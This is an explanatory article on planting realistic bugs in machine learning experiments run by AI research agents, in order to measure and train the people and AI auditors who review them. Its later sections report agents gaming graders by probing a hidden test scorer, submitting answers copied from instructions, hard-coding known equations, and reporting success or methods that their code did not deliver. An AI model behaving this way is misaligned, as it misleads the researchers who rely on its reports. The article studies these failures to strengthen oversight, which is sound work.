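# Making planted bugs resemble real errors in AI-generated machine learning code

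## Planted bugs in the review of AI-run experiments

A planted bug is a flaw that someone puts into a program or experiment on purpose, recording where it is and what is wrong. Software engineers have planted bugs since about 1970 to find out how well their testers work. AI systems now run machine learning experiments that someone has to review, and planting bugs in them can measure how much the reviewer catches. The accuracy of this measurement depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble the errors that AI systems make unprompted, because a reviewer who spots every crude planted bug may still miss most of what goes wrong in practice.

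AI research agents run these experiments. The agents are language models that use tools to write code, run it and report results with little human help. A person gives an agent a question, and hours or days later it returns code, data files, logs (records of what its programs did) and a written report. The person must then judge whether the result holds. This work is growing fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its newly merged code as of May 2026. The company says people are still better at some things, including deciding which results to trust, and it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

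Judging AI-run experiments can take a lot of expertise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original papers' authors then reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they knew more about them than most people who receive an agent's report would.

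An agent's final report is also a poor guide to whether its research is sound. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 agent runs, averaging about 92 steps each, and found many failures that leave no trace in the final text. For example, an agent may state a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method that it never ran. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) had a language model audit AI-run research for methodological flaws. The auditor's yes-or-no judgements were right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

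### Leakage, baselines, metrics, shapes and silent errors

A machine learning experiment usually has two stages. In training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model fits a set of examples. In evaluation, the program scores the model on other examples, called the test set, which represent the inputs the model will receive later.

*Data leakage* is an overlap between the training and evaluation data. It inflates the score because the model was trained on part of what it is tested on. For example, randomly splitting hospital scans puts scans of the same patient in both sets.

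A *baseline* is the method a new method is meant to improve on, often an older or simpler one. An improvement means little if the comparison is unfair to the baseline. For example, an agent might try forty settings for its own method but run the baseline only once, with the default settings.

An *evaluation metric* is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. An agent can compute a metric correctly but have chosen one that does not fit the question. For example, if 95 of 100 payments are honest, a fraud detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate.

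A *tensor* is an array of numbers, and its *shape* lists its size along each dimension. A set of 32 images of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, forms a tensor of shape (32, 28, 28). Many mismatched shapes stop a program at once, but numerical libraries automatically stretch some arrays to fit each other, so the program keeps running. For example, subtracting 32 correct values of shape (32) from 32 predictions of shape (32, 1) yields 1,024 differences, because each prediction is compared with every correct value. A model trained to minimize the squares of these differences drifts towards predicting the average correct value.

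A *silent error* lets the code finish and give a plausible but wrong result. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) contrasts silent bugs with crash bugs, which produce an exception, a hang or a memory fault that ordinary tools can detect. An example of a silent error is a script that extracts the wrong number as the final answer from each of a model's replies, so the experiment finishes but reports wrong scores. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists incorrect answer extraction and missing data normalization among the errors in agents' implementations.

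Watching an experiment run does not reliably expose such errors. *TTrace* (2025) describes a faulty training program whose loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, stayed close to the correct program's for many steps. People do sometimes find a bug because the outputs look odd. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recalls an evaluation in which two systems had identical scores because of a bug in preparing their outputs for scoring. If the bug had only shifted one score by a point or two, it would probably have gone unnoticed. The same project set out to reproduce experiments from five papers, and Reiter and colleagues found code bugs, reporting errors or similar problems in every paper they reproduced.

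### Why anyone plants bugs

An ordinary review lists the errors the reviewer found, but nobody knows which ones the reviewer missed. If a reviewer reports six problems in an agent's experiment, there may have been six or sixty, so the reviewer's detection rate (the share of errors present that they find) is unknown.

Checking a reviewer against a better one still leaves out the errors that the better reviewer misses. Fei and colleagues compared their automated judge with human experts on 50 runs. The judge found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked when it could inspect all the files, while a single model call that saw only the transcript found 63.5%. Neither figure accounts for failures the experts overlooked. Collections of past errors have the same gap. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on automated checks for machine learning code, cites an earlier tool, TrainCheck, that detected 18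 of 20 real silent errors, but someone had to notice all 20 before they could be used in a test.

Someone who plants twenty bugs in an experiment knows that it contains at least twenty, and can count how many of them the reviewer reports. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) describes the usual procedure, in which the testers do not know that bugs were planted and the organizer tracks the fraction of planted bugs they have found over time. The same count can be used to compare two reviewers, or the same reviewer with and without access to the logs, or to check whether a third hour of reading finds more bugs.

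Planting bugs can also train people. A reviewer who overlooks leakage in ordinary work usually never finds out and so learns nothing from the miss, but a record of the planted bugs allows correction the same day. An AI reviewer can learn from that record in much the same way. Gerald Weinberg originally proposed planting bugs in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971) as a way to train, motivate and evaluate programmers. He borrowed the idea from radar stations, which put artificial aircraft on the screen to keep their operators alert, but conceded that nobody could imitate a real bug as well as a radar system could imitate a real plane.

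The record used as ground truth for scoring lists only the planted bugs, not real errors that were already in the code. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) illustrates its method with faulty versions of a short program that one of its authors used regularly and believed correct. Making those versions accidentally exposed a real fault in the original. An organizer who scores every report outside the record as a false alarm would have marked that discovery as a mistake, so someone has to check the extra reports one by one.

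### The error-seeding estimate

Those extra reports, together with the planted bugs, make it possible to estimate how many real errors remain. This technique is called error seeding or fault seeding. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, credits it to Harlan Mills, who described it in a 1972 technical report at IBM.

Suppose an organizer plants S bugs and the reviewer finds s of them. The reviewer also finds n real errors, out of an unknown total N. If the reviewer finds the same share of real errors as of planted ones, then n/N = s/S, and rearranging gives

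N = S × n / s.

Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted bugs, a detection rate of 75%, and also finds 30 real errors. If the reviewer detects real errors at the same rate, the experiment had 30 / 0.75 = 40 real errors, and 10 of them remain in it.

The method of planting bugs comes from counting animals. *Fault-Based Testing* gives the example of a wildlife service that nets 1,000 chub from a lake, tags them and puts them back. Fishermen later report catching 50 tagged and 300 untagged chub, so the lake holds about 6,000 untagged ones. The service could also use the tagged chub to estimate the number of trout, but only if trout were as easy to catch as chub. Similarly, planted bugs can be used to estimate the number of real errors only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

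The estimate depends on the assumption that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. Suppose that in the example above, the reviewer finds only half of the real errors. Then the 30 found come from a total of 60, and 30 remain in the experiment. The organizer would still estimate a total of 40, with 10 remaining, because nothing they can observe has changed.

| Share of real errors the reviewer finds | Estimate | True number of real errors | Real errors still undetected |
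|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 33 | 3 |
| 75% (same as planted) | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 30 |

The estimated number of real errors equals the true number multiplied by the detection rate on real errors and divided by the detection rate on planted bugs. The work under review therefore looks cleaner than it is if the planted bugs are easier to find than real errors, and worse than it is if they are harder to find. Even without estimating a total, anyone who concludes that a reviewer who caught 75% of planted bugs also catches about 75% of agents' errors is assuming that the two are equally easy to find.

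Resemblance to real errors matters just as much when a review finds only the planted bugs. Under Pfleeger's rule, if testers find all S planted bugs and no real errors, their confidence that the program has no errors is S/(S + 1), which is 91% for ten planted bugs and 98% for 49. Finding ten conspicuous shape errors would satisfy the rule but provide very little evidence about whether the test data had leaked into training.

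Chance adds a further error, which is easier to deal with. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, gives the example of a program with 80 real errors and 20 planted ones, in which a tester finds 25 errors. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate of real errors is exactly right. If 6 are, it drops to 63, and if 4 are, it rises to 105. In another of the report's examples, the estimate is 156 errors, including planted ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 88 to 328. Planting more bugs narrows such intervals but does not correct for differences in difficulty between planted and real bugs. With 2,000 planted bugs and 1,500 of them found, the organizer in the earlier example would still estimate 40 when the answer is 60, and would be far more confident in that estimate.

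People who worked on the method knew this early on. The Air Force report describes a general impression, backed by little hard data, that any tester will find some errors while others are consistently hard to find. It considers sorting the errors by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each class. In its example, a program contains 1,200 easy errors, 600 medium ones and 200 hard ones. The tester finds 480 easy errors, 100 medium ones and no hard ones, and in the ideal case the method gives the right totals for the easy and medium classes. It gives no estimate for the hard class, which a reviewer would most like to know about. The remedy also requires someone to judge, just by looking at an error, how hard it was to find.

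Another way to estimate the number of errors, without planting any, is to compare what two independent reviewers find. In Pfleeger's example, one group finds 25 faults and another finds 30, with 15 in common. The first group found half of the second group's faults, so its detection rate is about half and the estimated total is 50. But if some errors are hard for everybody, both groups will find mostly the easy ones, and the heavy overlap will produce an estimate that covers only the easy errors. If the reviewers search in different ways, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. For two AI reviewers built on similar models, shared blind spots seem the more likely problem.

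The remaining option is to make the planted bugs more like real ones. Pfleeger suggests drawing them from the records of similar past projects, but notes that nobody knows a program's typical faults before finding them, and that projects that look alike can differ in unexpected ways. The records also include only errors that somebody caught, so they provide no examples of errors that every reviewer missed.

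## What it means for a planted bug to resemble a real error

Planted bugs can resemble real errors in the mix of errors (the share of each kind in the whole set), the form of each edit (its size, place and style), the behaviour it causes (which checks fail and which numbers change) or its difficulty (the chance that a reviewer finds it). A set of planted bugs can match real errors in one of these respects and differ greatly in another, so making them more realistic first requires deciding which respects should match.

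### Mix, form, behaviour and difficulty

The mix of error types is a property of a whole set of bugs, and it depends on the kind of code being written. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) had seven language models write 400 Python classes from real open-source projects and compared the failures with those on hand-made exercises. Failing code for the exercises mostly ran but gave wrong answers, while failing code for the real classes more often tried to use a property that an object did not have or a value of the wrong type. Someone who took the mix from the exercises would therefore plant too many logic errors and too few property and type errors.

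A set of planted bugs can match the real mix of error types and still be far too easy to find. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's errors are leakage, and the organizer plants nine leaks for every shape error. If each leak is a line that loads a file called "test_labels" into the training data, a reviewer would find every leak within minutes.

A planted bug resembles a real error in form if it looks like one to someone reading the code. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert bugs into working machine learning projects, then had Claude Opus 5 rate from 1 to 5 how plausibly a competent engineer could have made each one by accident. One bug with a top rating switches a neural network into training mode once, before the training loop, instead of at the start of every pass through the training data. The network then stays in evaluation mode after the first check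 on validation data (examples set aside for monitoring progress). In a project on dog breeds, this froze some of the network's internal statistics for 44 of 45 passes. Bugs rated 1 were plain sabotage, such as hard-coding an invented fact about the dataset. The scale is based on mistakes a human engineer might make, and an AI agent's mistakes may look different.

An edit can look like a real error and have no effect. Training mode matters only to certain parts of a network, so misplacing the line that sets it changes nothing in a network without those parts. Of the 364 edits in Wu and colleagues' original pool, 97 did not materially change the score on the test data. A reviewer who passes over a harmless edit has arguably missed nothing, but would still be marked as having missed a bug unless someone had measured the edit's effect.

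Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Vs. Semantic similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, compared form with behaviour directly, using 509 real faults in Java programs and four tools that plant faults automatically. They measured form by the overlap in text between the planted and the real fault. For behaviour, they ran each project's tests and looked at which ones failed. If the real fault makes a set R of tests fail and the planted fault a set P, their score is

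|R ∩ P| / √(|R| × |P|),

where the numerator counts the tests that fail in both cases. The score is 1 if exactly the same tests fail and 0 if there is no overlap. For example, if a real fault makes four tests fail and a planted one makes those four and five others fail, the score is 4/√36, or 0.67.

In one example from Ojdanic and colleagues, a planted fault behaves like the real one but is written differently. In the real fault, the programmer used a value without first checking that it existed. The planting tool kept the check but replaced its condition with "true", so that it always passed. The two programs do the same thing, but their text overlap was only 0.48. Across all the tools, the researchers found no link between similarity in text and similarity in behaviour, except where the planted fault copied the real one exactly. Most edits whose text was almost identical to a real fault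 behaved very differently from it.

Machine learning experiments often have no such tests, so behaviour has to be compared through what a reviewer could observe: whether the program crashes, how the loss falls during training, and what happens to the validation score, the test score and the baseline's score. In one of Wu and colleagues' projects, a label index that was off by one left the validation score at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017. A similar slip that lowered both scores would be the same kind of error in nearly the same code, but a reviewer could notice it from the validation score. The team examined some models' repairs bug by bug, and all of those models fixed fewer of the bugs that left the validation score intact than of the bugs that lowered it.

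Difficulty depends on the reviewer and their tools as well as on the bug. Suppose reviewers find a subtle leak and a wrong constant deep in a settings file 40% of the time each. The two bugs are equally difficult but otherwise different. If the reviewers then get a script that counts the records shared by the training and test data, they may catch nearly every leak of that type, but they will miss the constant as often as before.

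In airport security, a fake threat can look real but be unrealistically easy to find. Many airports project X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' baggage, both to train the officers who inspect them and to measure how many threats they detect. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers at one airport to judge a sample of these images. The officers judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun that may look authentic but lies on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide one. Officers at the airport detected 88% of the projected threats, but this figure does not measure how many well-hidden ones they would detect.

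### Splitting the gap between planted and real detection rates

The effect of the wrong mix can be separated from the effect of unrealistic bugs. For each kind of error, let p be its share of real errors and q its share of planted bugs, and let r(real) and r(planted) be the detection rates. The overall rates are weighted averages:

planted rate = Σ q × r(planted)

real rate = Σ p × r(real)

Here Σ means adding up over all kinds. Now imagine a third set, made of planted bugs but in the real mix. The reviewer would find Σ p × r(planted) of it. Moving from the actual planted set to this imaginary one changes only the mix, and moving from there to the real errors changes only the bugs. Adding the two steps gives

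planted rate − real rate = Σ (q − p) × r(planted) + Σ p × (r(planted) − r(real)).

The first sum is the error due to the wrong mix. The second is the error due to planted bugs that are easier or harder to find than real errors of the same kind.

Suppose an organizer plants shape errors and leaks in equal numbers, and a reviewer finds 90% of the shape errors and 50% of the leaks, or 70% overall. In the agent's actual work, 10% of errors are shape errors and 90% are leaks. The reviewer still finds 90% of the real shape errors but only 40% of the real leaks, so the detection rate for real errors is 45%.

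| Kind | Planted mix | Real mix | Planted bugs found | Real errors found | Gap due to mix | Gap due to bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape error | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% | +36 points | 0 |
| Leakage | 50% | 90% | 50% | 40% | −20 points | +9 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | 70% | 45% | +16 points | +9 points |

Testing on the planted bugs overstates the reviewer's performance by 25 points. Planting too many shape errors accounts for 16 of those points, and planting leaks that are too easy to catch accounts for the other 9.

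Demographers have long split differences between rates in this way. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) recounts that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955. Her version weights each part by the average of the two groups, which in the example would attribute 18 points to the mix and 7 to the bugs. The table uses planted bugs in the real mix, and using real errors in the planted mix instead would attribute 20 points to the mix and 5 to the bugs. The total is always 25, but the division depends partly on the choice of reference. The table's version is the useful one here because its first term is the amount an organizer can remove by correcting the mix.

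The two terms can also cancel. If the organizer in the example had made the planted leaks so obscure that the reviewer found none, the planted rate would be half of 90%, or 45%, the same as the true rate. The mix would contribute +36 points and the bugs −36. A match between the overall rates is therefore weak evidence that the planted bugs are realistic, and the match could easily disappear with another reviewer.

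### What reweighting repairs

An organizer who knows the real mix of errors can correct for a wrong mix of planted bugs without planting new ones. They compute the detection rate for each kind separately, then average the rates, weighting each by that kind's real share. In the example, this gives 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%, which reduces the gap to the true rate from 25 points to 9.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the real mix. Reviewers find planted leaks 40 points less often than planted shape errors, so if the organizer overstates the share of leaks by ten points, the result falls by four points. Published counts of agents' errors may also need converting into shares of errors, because some are shares of runs. For example, Fei and colleagues report overclaiming in 78% of runs and a poorly matched metric in 68%.

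Reweighting costs precision if the organizer planted few examples of a common real kind. Suppose they planted 90 shape errors and only 10 leaks. Leaks make up 90% of the weighted average, so each of the ten counts for nine percentage points, and one lucky catch moves the result from 54% to 63%. If the reviewer finds or misses each bug independently, the standard error of the reweighted rate is

√(Σ p² × r(planted) × (1 − r(planted)) / n),

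where n is the number of planted bugs of each kind. This comes to about 14 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 26% to 82%. Planting the same 100 bugs in the real mix would have given a standard error of about 5 points. For this purpose, the 100 badly chosen bugs are worth about 12 well-chosen ones. If the organizer planted no leaks at all, there is nothing to reweight.

An uneven sample can still be sensible when the true shares are known. Riz à Porta and colleagues raised the share of missed threats in their sample from about a tenth to a quarter so that they had enough to analyse, then corrected the officers' ratings for the change.

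Reweighting cannot remove the remaining 9 points in the example because it changes only how much each kind of bug counts. The only detection rate available for leakage is the 50% measured on planted leaks. Correcting that figure requires the detection rate on real leaks, which the organizer planted bugs to estimate.

This second term can be large even within one narrowly defined kind of bug. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained a model to detect uses of the wrong variable. It was close to perfect on planted examples, but when they replaced these with real bugs of the same kind from public code, the share it found fell by 56%. Part of this drop probably occurred because the model had trained on bugs planted in the same way as those in the first test. A reviewer who has never seen the planting method might show a smaller drop.

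Wu and colleagues' ratings show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the bugs rated 4 or 5 for realism, against 27–28% of the cruder ones. Among projects with ten bugs each, it removed 12 of 93 realistic bugs and 29 of 104 others. This suggests that crude planted bugs make a reviewer look better than it is, though repairing a bug is a different task from reporting it. The realistic bugs may also have been of different kinds from the others, which would explain some of the difference. And a model asked to rate realism may rate bugs highly simply because they are subtle.

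Using finer categories can sometimes move part of the second term into the first. Suppose the planted leaks in the example are of two types. Half are records that appear in both datasets, which reviewers find 70% of the time, and half are preprocessing steps that use the test data, which they find 30% of the time. That gives the 50% in the table. If three quarters of real leaks are of the preprocessing type, and reviewers find each type as often as when it is planted, they will find 40% of real leaks. The 9-point gap then comes entirely from planting the two types in the wrong proportions, and reweighting by type removes it. But the organizer has to know how common each type is among real leaks, and has fewer planted bugs of each type for estimating its detection rate.

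The other way to reduce the second term is to measure the detection rate directly on some real errors, but a fair sample is hard to get. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used both bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code and natural bugs that people had already flagged. The natural bugs were typically easier to spot, since a person had already caught them.

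Testing reviewers only on known errors can overstate how well they detect real errors in general. Suppose half of all real errors are easy, with an 80% chance of being caught by any given reviewer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The true detection rate is 50%. But 80% of the errors a first reviewer catches will be easy, so a second reviewer of equal skill, working independently, will catch 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of them. This is 18 points above the true rate, even though every error in the sample is real. Choosing a few experiments at random and examining them far more thoroughly than in any ordinary review would give a fairer sample.

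### Measuring reviewers and training them

For measuring a reviewer, difficulty and the mix matter most. Form and behaviour do not appear in the equation, so a planted bug could look nothing like an agent's work and still give the right measurement, provided the reviewer found it exactly as often as real errors of its kind.

In practice, an organizer cannot directly check whether planted bugs are as hard to find as real errors, so the best available guides are the bugs' form and behaviour. Which of the two deserves more care depends on how the reviewer works. Someone who reads code reacts to its form, while someone who reruns experiments reacts to its behaviour. This matters when comparing reviewers. Suppose the planted bugs behave realistically but stand out as clumsy code. A reviewer who reads the code might find 80% of them but only 40% of real errors, while one who reruns the experiments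 finds 60% of both. The test would rank the first reviewer higher, even though the second finds more real errors. To compare several reviewers, it is therefore not enough for planted bugs to be as hard to find as real errors for one of them.

How often bugs occur can also matter. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that officers screening bags detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become more willing to say a bag is safe. If code reviewers respond the same way, a test with many planted bugs will overstate how well they find errors in ordinary work, even if each bug is an exact copy of a real error. This difference falls in the second term of the equation, so correcting the mix does not remove it.

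When planted bugs are used for training, the goal is for the reviewer to find more real errors afterwards, so the score during practice does not need to predict anything. Behaviour matters a great deal because the reviewer must learn to notice signs that are also present in real errors. For example, someone who has traced a suspiciously high score back to patients shared between the training and test data can do it again in other code. Form matters mainly because a peculiar style would teach the reviewer to look for that style. An exact match in mix or difficulty matters much less.

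The evidence for this comes from training models, not people. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The planted bugs were harder and more severe than the known real ones, and the team listed this mismatch as a key limitation. Yet critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse on both real and planted bugs. Jingxuan He and colleagues got their best detectors by training first on about 150,000 planted bugs of each kind and then on a few hundred real ones, and leaving out either stage gave worse results. But they tested only on real bugs, because a test on planted ones would not reflect practical use.

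Wu and colleagues tried different mixes of difficulty when training a small model to repair planted bugs. After training on projects with few bugs, then more, then many, the model repaired 73% of the projects with one bug, compared with 50% after training on easy projects alone and 23% after training on hard ones alone. The mixed training also raised the share it resolved of a set of real issues in general software from 24% to 33%, while training on only easy or only hard projects lowered that share. The mixed training included several times as many example repairs, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the model improved without the planted bugs having to match the difficulty of real ones.

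A drill can reasonably include rare, serious errors more often than they occur in real work. Suppose a certain kind of leak affects one experiment in 200 and invalidates every conclusion drawn from it. A reviewer who checks two experiments a week would see it about once every two years, too rarely to learn from. The practice time given to an error should depend on how much harm it does and how much practice helps, as well as how often it occurs. Airports apply the same reasoning when they show security officers bombs far more often than passengers carry them.

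Reviewers may come to expect the rare error everywhere. He et al. found a similar problem in their first bug detector, which they trained on equal numbers of buggy and correct programs. When they added enough correct code to the test to make bugs as rare as in practice, only 3% of the detector's alarms were right. To fix this, they made bugs rare in the second stage of training too. A course for human reviewers could similarly end with ordinary experiments, many with no planted bugs, and count false alarms as well as misses.

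A measurement can also account for severity if the organizer weights each kind of error by the harm it does. Suppose 99% of errors are minor and a reviewer finds 80% of them. The other 1% are grave and do 100 times as much harm each, and the reviewer finds only 20% of them. The reviewer then finds 79% of all errors but prevents only about half of the harm. The factor of 100 is a judgement that others may dispute, so the organizer should publish the detection rate for each kind so that readers can apply their own weights.

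## Which errors AI research agents make

By late 2026, several research groups had counted failures in experiments run by AI agents. In many of these failures, the program finishes and returns a plausible number that does not answer the research question. The code may implement something simpler than the method in the report, test a model on data that already contain the answer, or compute the wrong metric. Leakage and shape errors appear much less often in these counts. However, each group defined and searched for errors in its own way, and none directly measured the proportion of each error type.

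### Failures in 800 audited runs

The largest count comes from Fei and colleagues, who built 100 tasks from published papers in seven fields, including biology, physics and medicine, and gave every task to eight AI models working as agents. They told each agent what researchers had believed before the paper and what question remained open, but not the paper's method or result. The agent then had four hours to investigate and write a report. Thirty of the tasks also had a numerical target, such as a published score to beat, and the other 70 were open-ended.

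Experts read complete runs, including the code and logs, and sorted the failures they noticed into 45 patterns. An AI judge based on Claude Opus 5 then examined all 800 runs and recorded 12,712 hits, where a hit means a run shows a pattern at least once. The average run showed about 16 of the 45 patterns.

Three experts also labelled 50 of the runs, and 85% of the judge's hits agreed with their labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 between the judge and the experts. It was 0.85 among the experts, after five rounds of refining the definitions.

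Most often, in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work and delivered the report without fixing it. In 60.8% of runs, the agent acknowledged contrary evidence and then ignored it in its conclusions. One such agent compared a simple model with a neural network at forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had barely learned anything, explaining about 8% of the variation in the data when, as the agent noted, more than 60% is typical. In its own review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable" but still opened the abstract with it.

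The study's instructions probably raised the 82.5% figure, because they required the agent to append a peer review naming the report's weakest point but didn't require it to revise the report afterwards. Even so, a reviewer can find some real flaws just by reading the agent's admissions about its own work, whereas a planted bug comes with no admission unless the planter writes one.

In 72.1% of runs, the code differed fundamentally from the method the agent described. For example, an agent studying gravitational waves claimed to use a published high-precision calculation of how orbiting bodies lose energy, but its code used a hand-written approximation. The program ran, and only comparing the code with the report would expose the substitution.

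Circular validation occurred in 69.0% of runs. The agent tested its method on data or assumptions that already contained the answer, so the test could hardly fail. In one task, the agent was supposed to learn the behaviour of a chaotic system from noisy observations. It hard-coded the equations that had generated the data, and its prediction error was exactly zero. In several other published cases, an agent simulated data for a scientific question and then reported as a finding a relationship that it had built into the simulation. This kind of error may be less common in machine learning experiments that come with a real dataset.

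In 68.1% of runs, the agent chose a metric that did not reflect the research objective. One agent reported the gap in technology adoption between small and larger firms, when the original paper had measured prediction error. But the agent had not seen that paper, so some of these runs may have been counted as errors because the agent failed to guess the original metric. Someone who plants a wrong metric needs to state the objective clearly enough for a reviewer to see that the metric is wrong.

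Engineering faults, such as crashes, numerical instability and unusable output files, made up only 7.9% of hits, but a quarter of runs had an execution fault or numerical instability. The category leaves out many mistakes that a programmer would call bugs, because Fei and colleagues sorted failures by their presumed cause. For example, they counted code that departs from the described method as a failure of grounding (the link between claims and evidence).

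### Leakage, weak baselines and a wrong axis

The judge recorded leakage in 81 of the 800 runs, or 10.1%, and raised it with reservations in another 48. This category covers leaked test data, cherry-picked results, and grader-fitting, which means tuning a method to the program that scores it. In one run on detecting network intrusions, the agent called the scoring service 128 times, trying different alarm thresholds and keeping those that scored best on the hidden test data. Another agent found the exact solution to an equation in the task's instructions and submitted it without training a model.

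Neither case resembles a dataset with the same patient in both the training and test data. The 81 runs may include such overlaps, but the published counts do not report them separately. The counts also do not give an upper limit on leakage, because another pattern, found in 43.8% of runs, covers success through hidden bugs, data leaks or luck.

How often grader-fitting occurs also depends on whether the task has a grader. Fei and colleagues associate it with the 30 tasks that had a numerical target, which account for 240 runs. If all 81 hits came from those runs, their rate would be 34%. An organizer whose agents can see a test score while they work should therefore expect a rate above the overall 10.1%.

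Missing or weak baselines were much more common. They affected 374 runs (46.8%), and the judge had reservations about another 163. The count includes missing ablations, which are experiments that remove one component of a method to see whether it matters. In one case, an agent found that a simple tree-based model predicted energy use with an error of 6%, against 49% for a neural network. But the agent had given the energy use of previous hours to the tree-based model and not to the network. The agent's own analysis later showed that the previous hour's use was the most important input. Both models trained and ran normally, so a reviewer would have to compare their inputs to find the problem.

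Another published case is a silent shape error. An agent was measuring the error of weather forecasts on a grid of 240 longitudes by 121 latitudes. Its first attempt stopped because two arrays had incompatible shapes. The agent corrected the array in the numerator of its formula but left the denominator counting latitudes instead of longitudes. Every forecast error was therefore too large by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41, and the agent reported 37.9 metres instead of 26.9. The comparison between forecasting systems still looked right because the same factor applied to all of them.

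The bug survived because the agent had repaired only the part that caused a crash, and a reviewer with the logs could trace the bug to that repair. Someone planting bugs could copy this history as well as the final mistake.

### Controlled tests of leakage and metrics

Auditors cannot easily tell from a finished run whether an agent used test data in training, so Luo and colleagues designed an experiment in which this would show in the score. They invented a task that no model could have seen before, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They then reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that a model had seen the test labels.

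They ran this test 20 times on each of two open-source systems that take research from initial idea to finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Neither system used the test data in training, but in seven of the 40 runs, the system used only part of the supplied data or invented a dataset. Three of those runs scored 100%. Some of the resulting papers did not disclose the change, so a reader would have assumed the score came from the original data.

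The test could have missed small leaks. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60%, and a leak could have raised such a score by ten points without taking it past the ceiling. The experiment is good evidence against wholesale training on the test set in these two systems, but weaker evidence against a few records shared between the training and test sets or a preprocessing step that uses test data.

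The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both used test scores to choose which results to pursue. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A test score selected this way is too optimistic even if no test examples enter the training data.

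The researchers supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and added noise that lowered one more than the other. They found no sign that the systems picked whichever measure made their results look better. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, including the ten where it made the result look worse. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither requested measure in 16 of 40 runs, and used alternatives such as training loss. A realistic wrong metric may therefore make a result look worse, or have no consistent effect on it.

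Luo and colleagues needed 100 projects with leakage to test their AI auditor. Because leakage is rare, they planted it by hand, changing the code so that the training set included the test set and altering the logs to match. Given the paper, logs and code, the auditor flagged 83% of the leaky projects and 22% of the clean ones. The planted leaks were blatant, and the auditor might do much worse on the subtler leaks that agents make by accident.

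### Reproductions and earlier benchmarks

Agents make different errors when they have to follow a known method. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 30 attempts by agents to reproduce well-known machine learning papers. The agents had limited computing power and worked from a written specification of the method, data, baselines and metrics. Thirteen attempts passed every check. The categories of error could overlap. Sixteen attempts were incomplete, six altered the experimental procedure, and five lost or replaced an essential part of the method or comparison. In four, the small scale or altered procedure reversed the original conclusion.

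Many of these changes saved computation or avoided a technical obstacle. When reproducing PEGASUS, a model for summarizing text, the agent could not download the pretrained model, so it trained one from scratch on 50,000 examples. That model performed worse than the baselines it should have beaten. In another attempt, all nine runs on simulated robot control crashed, but the agent reported success in continuous control based on CartPole, a simple balancing task with only two possible actions. In two attempts, the agent never ran a baseline needed to test the paper's main claim.

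Such substitutions are useful models for planted bugs because agents make them for ordinary reasons. A planter could shorten a baseline's training after a timeout, leave the timeout in the log, and omit the change from the report. But one of Yu and colleagues' categories includes a reproduction that failed a check only because its results file had an unexpected name. Planting that error would test how well a reviewer follows formatting rules, not whether they can judge an experiment.

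Earlier agents failed more often before they had a result to review. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 461 tasks from 51 machine learning papers, with partial code and 40 minutes for each. The best combination of agent and model completed 0.5% of the tasks it was fully checked on. Missing parts of the implementation accounted for 39.7% of the failures analyzed, wrong software setups for 29.4%, and faulty scripts or missing files for 23.8%. Incomplete metric code and incomplete data preparation each accounted for about 2%.

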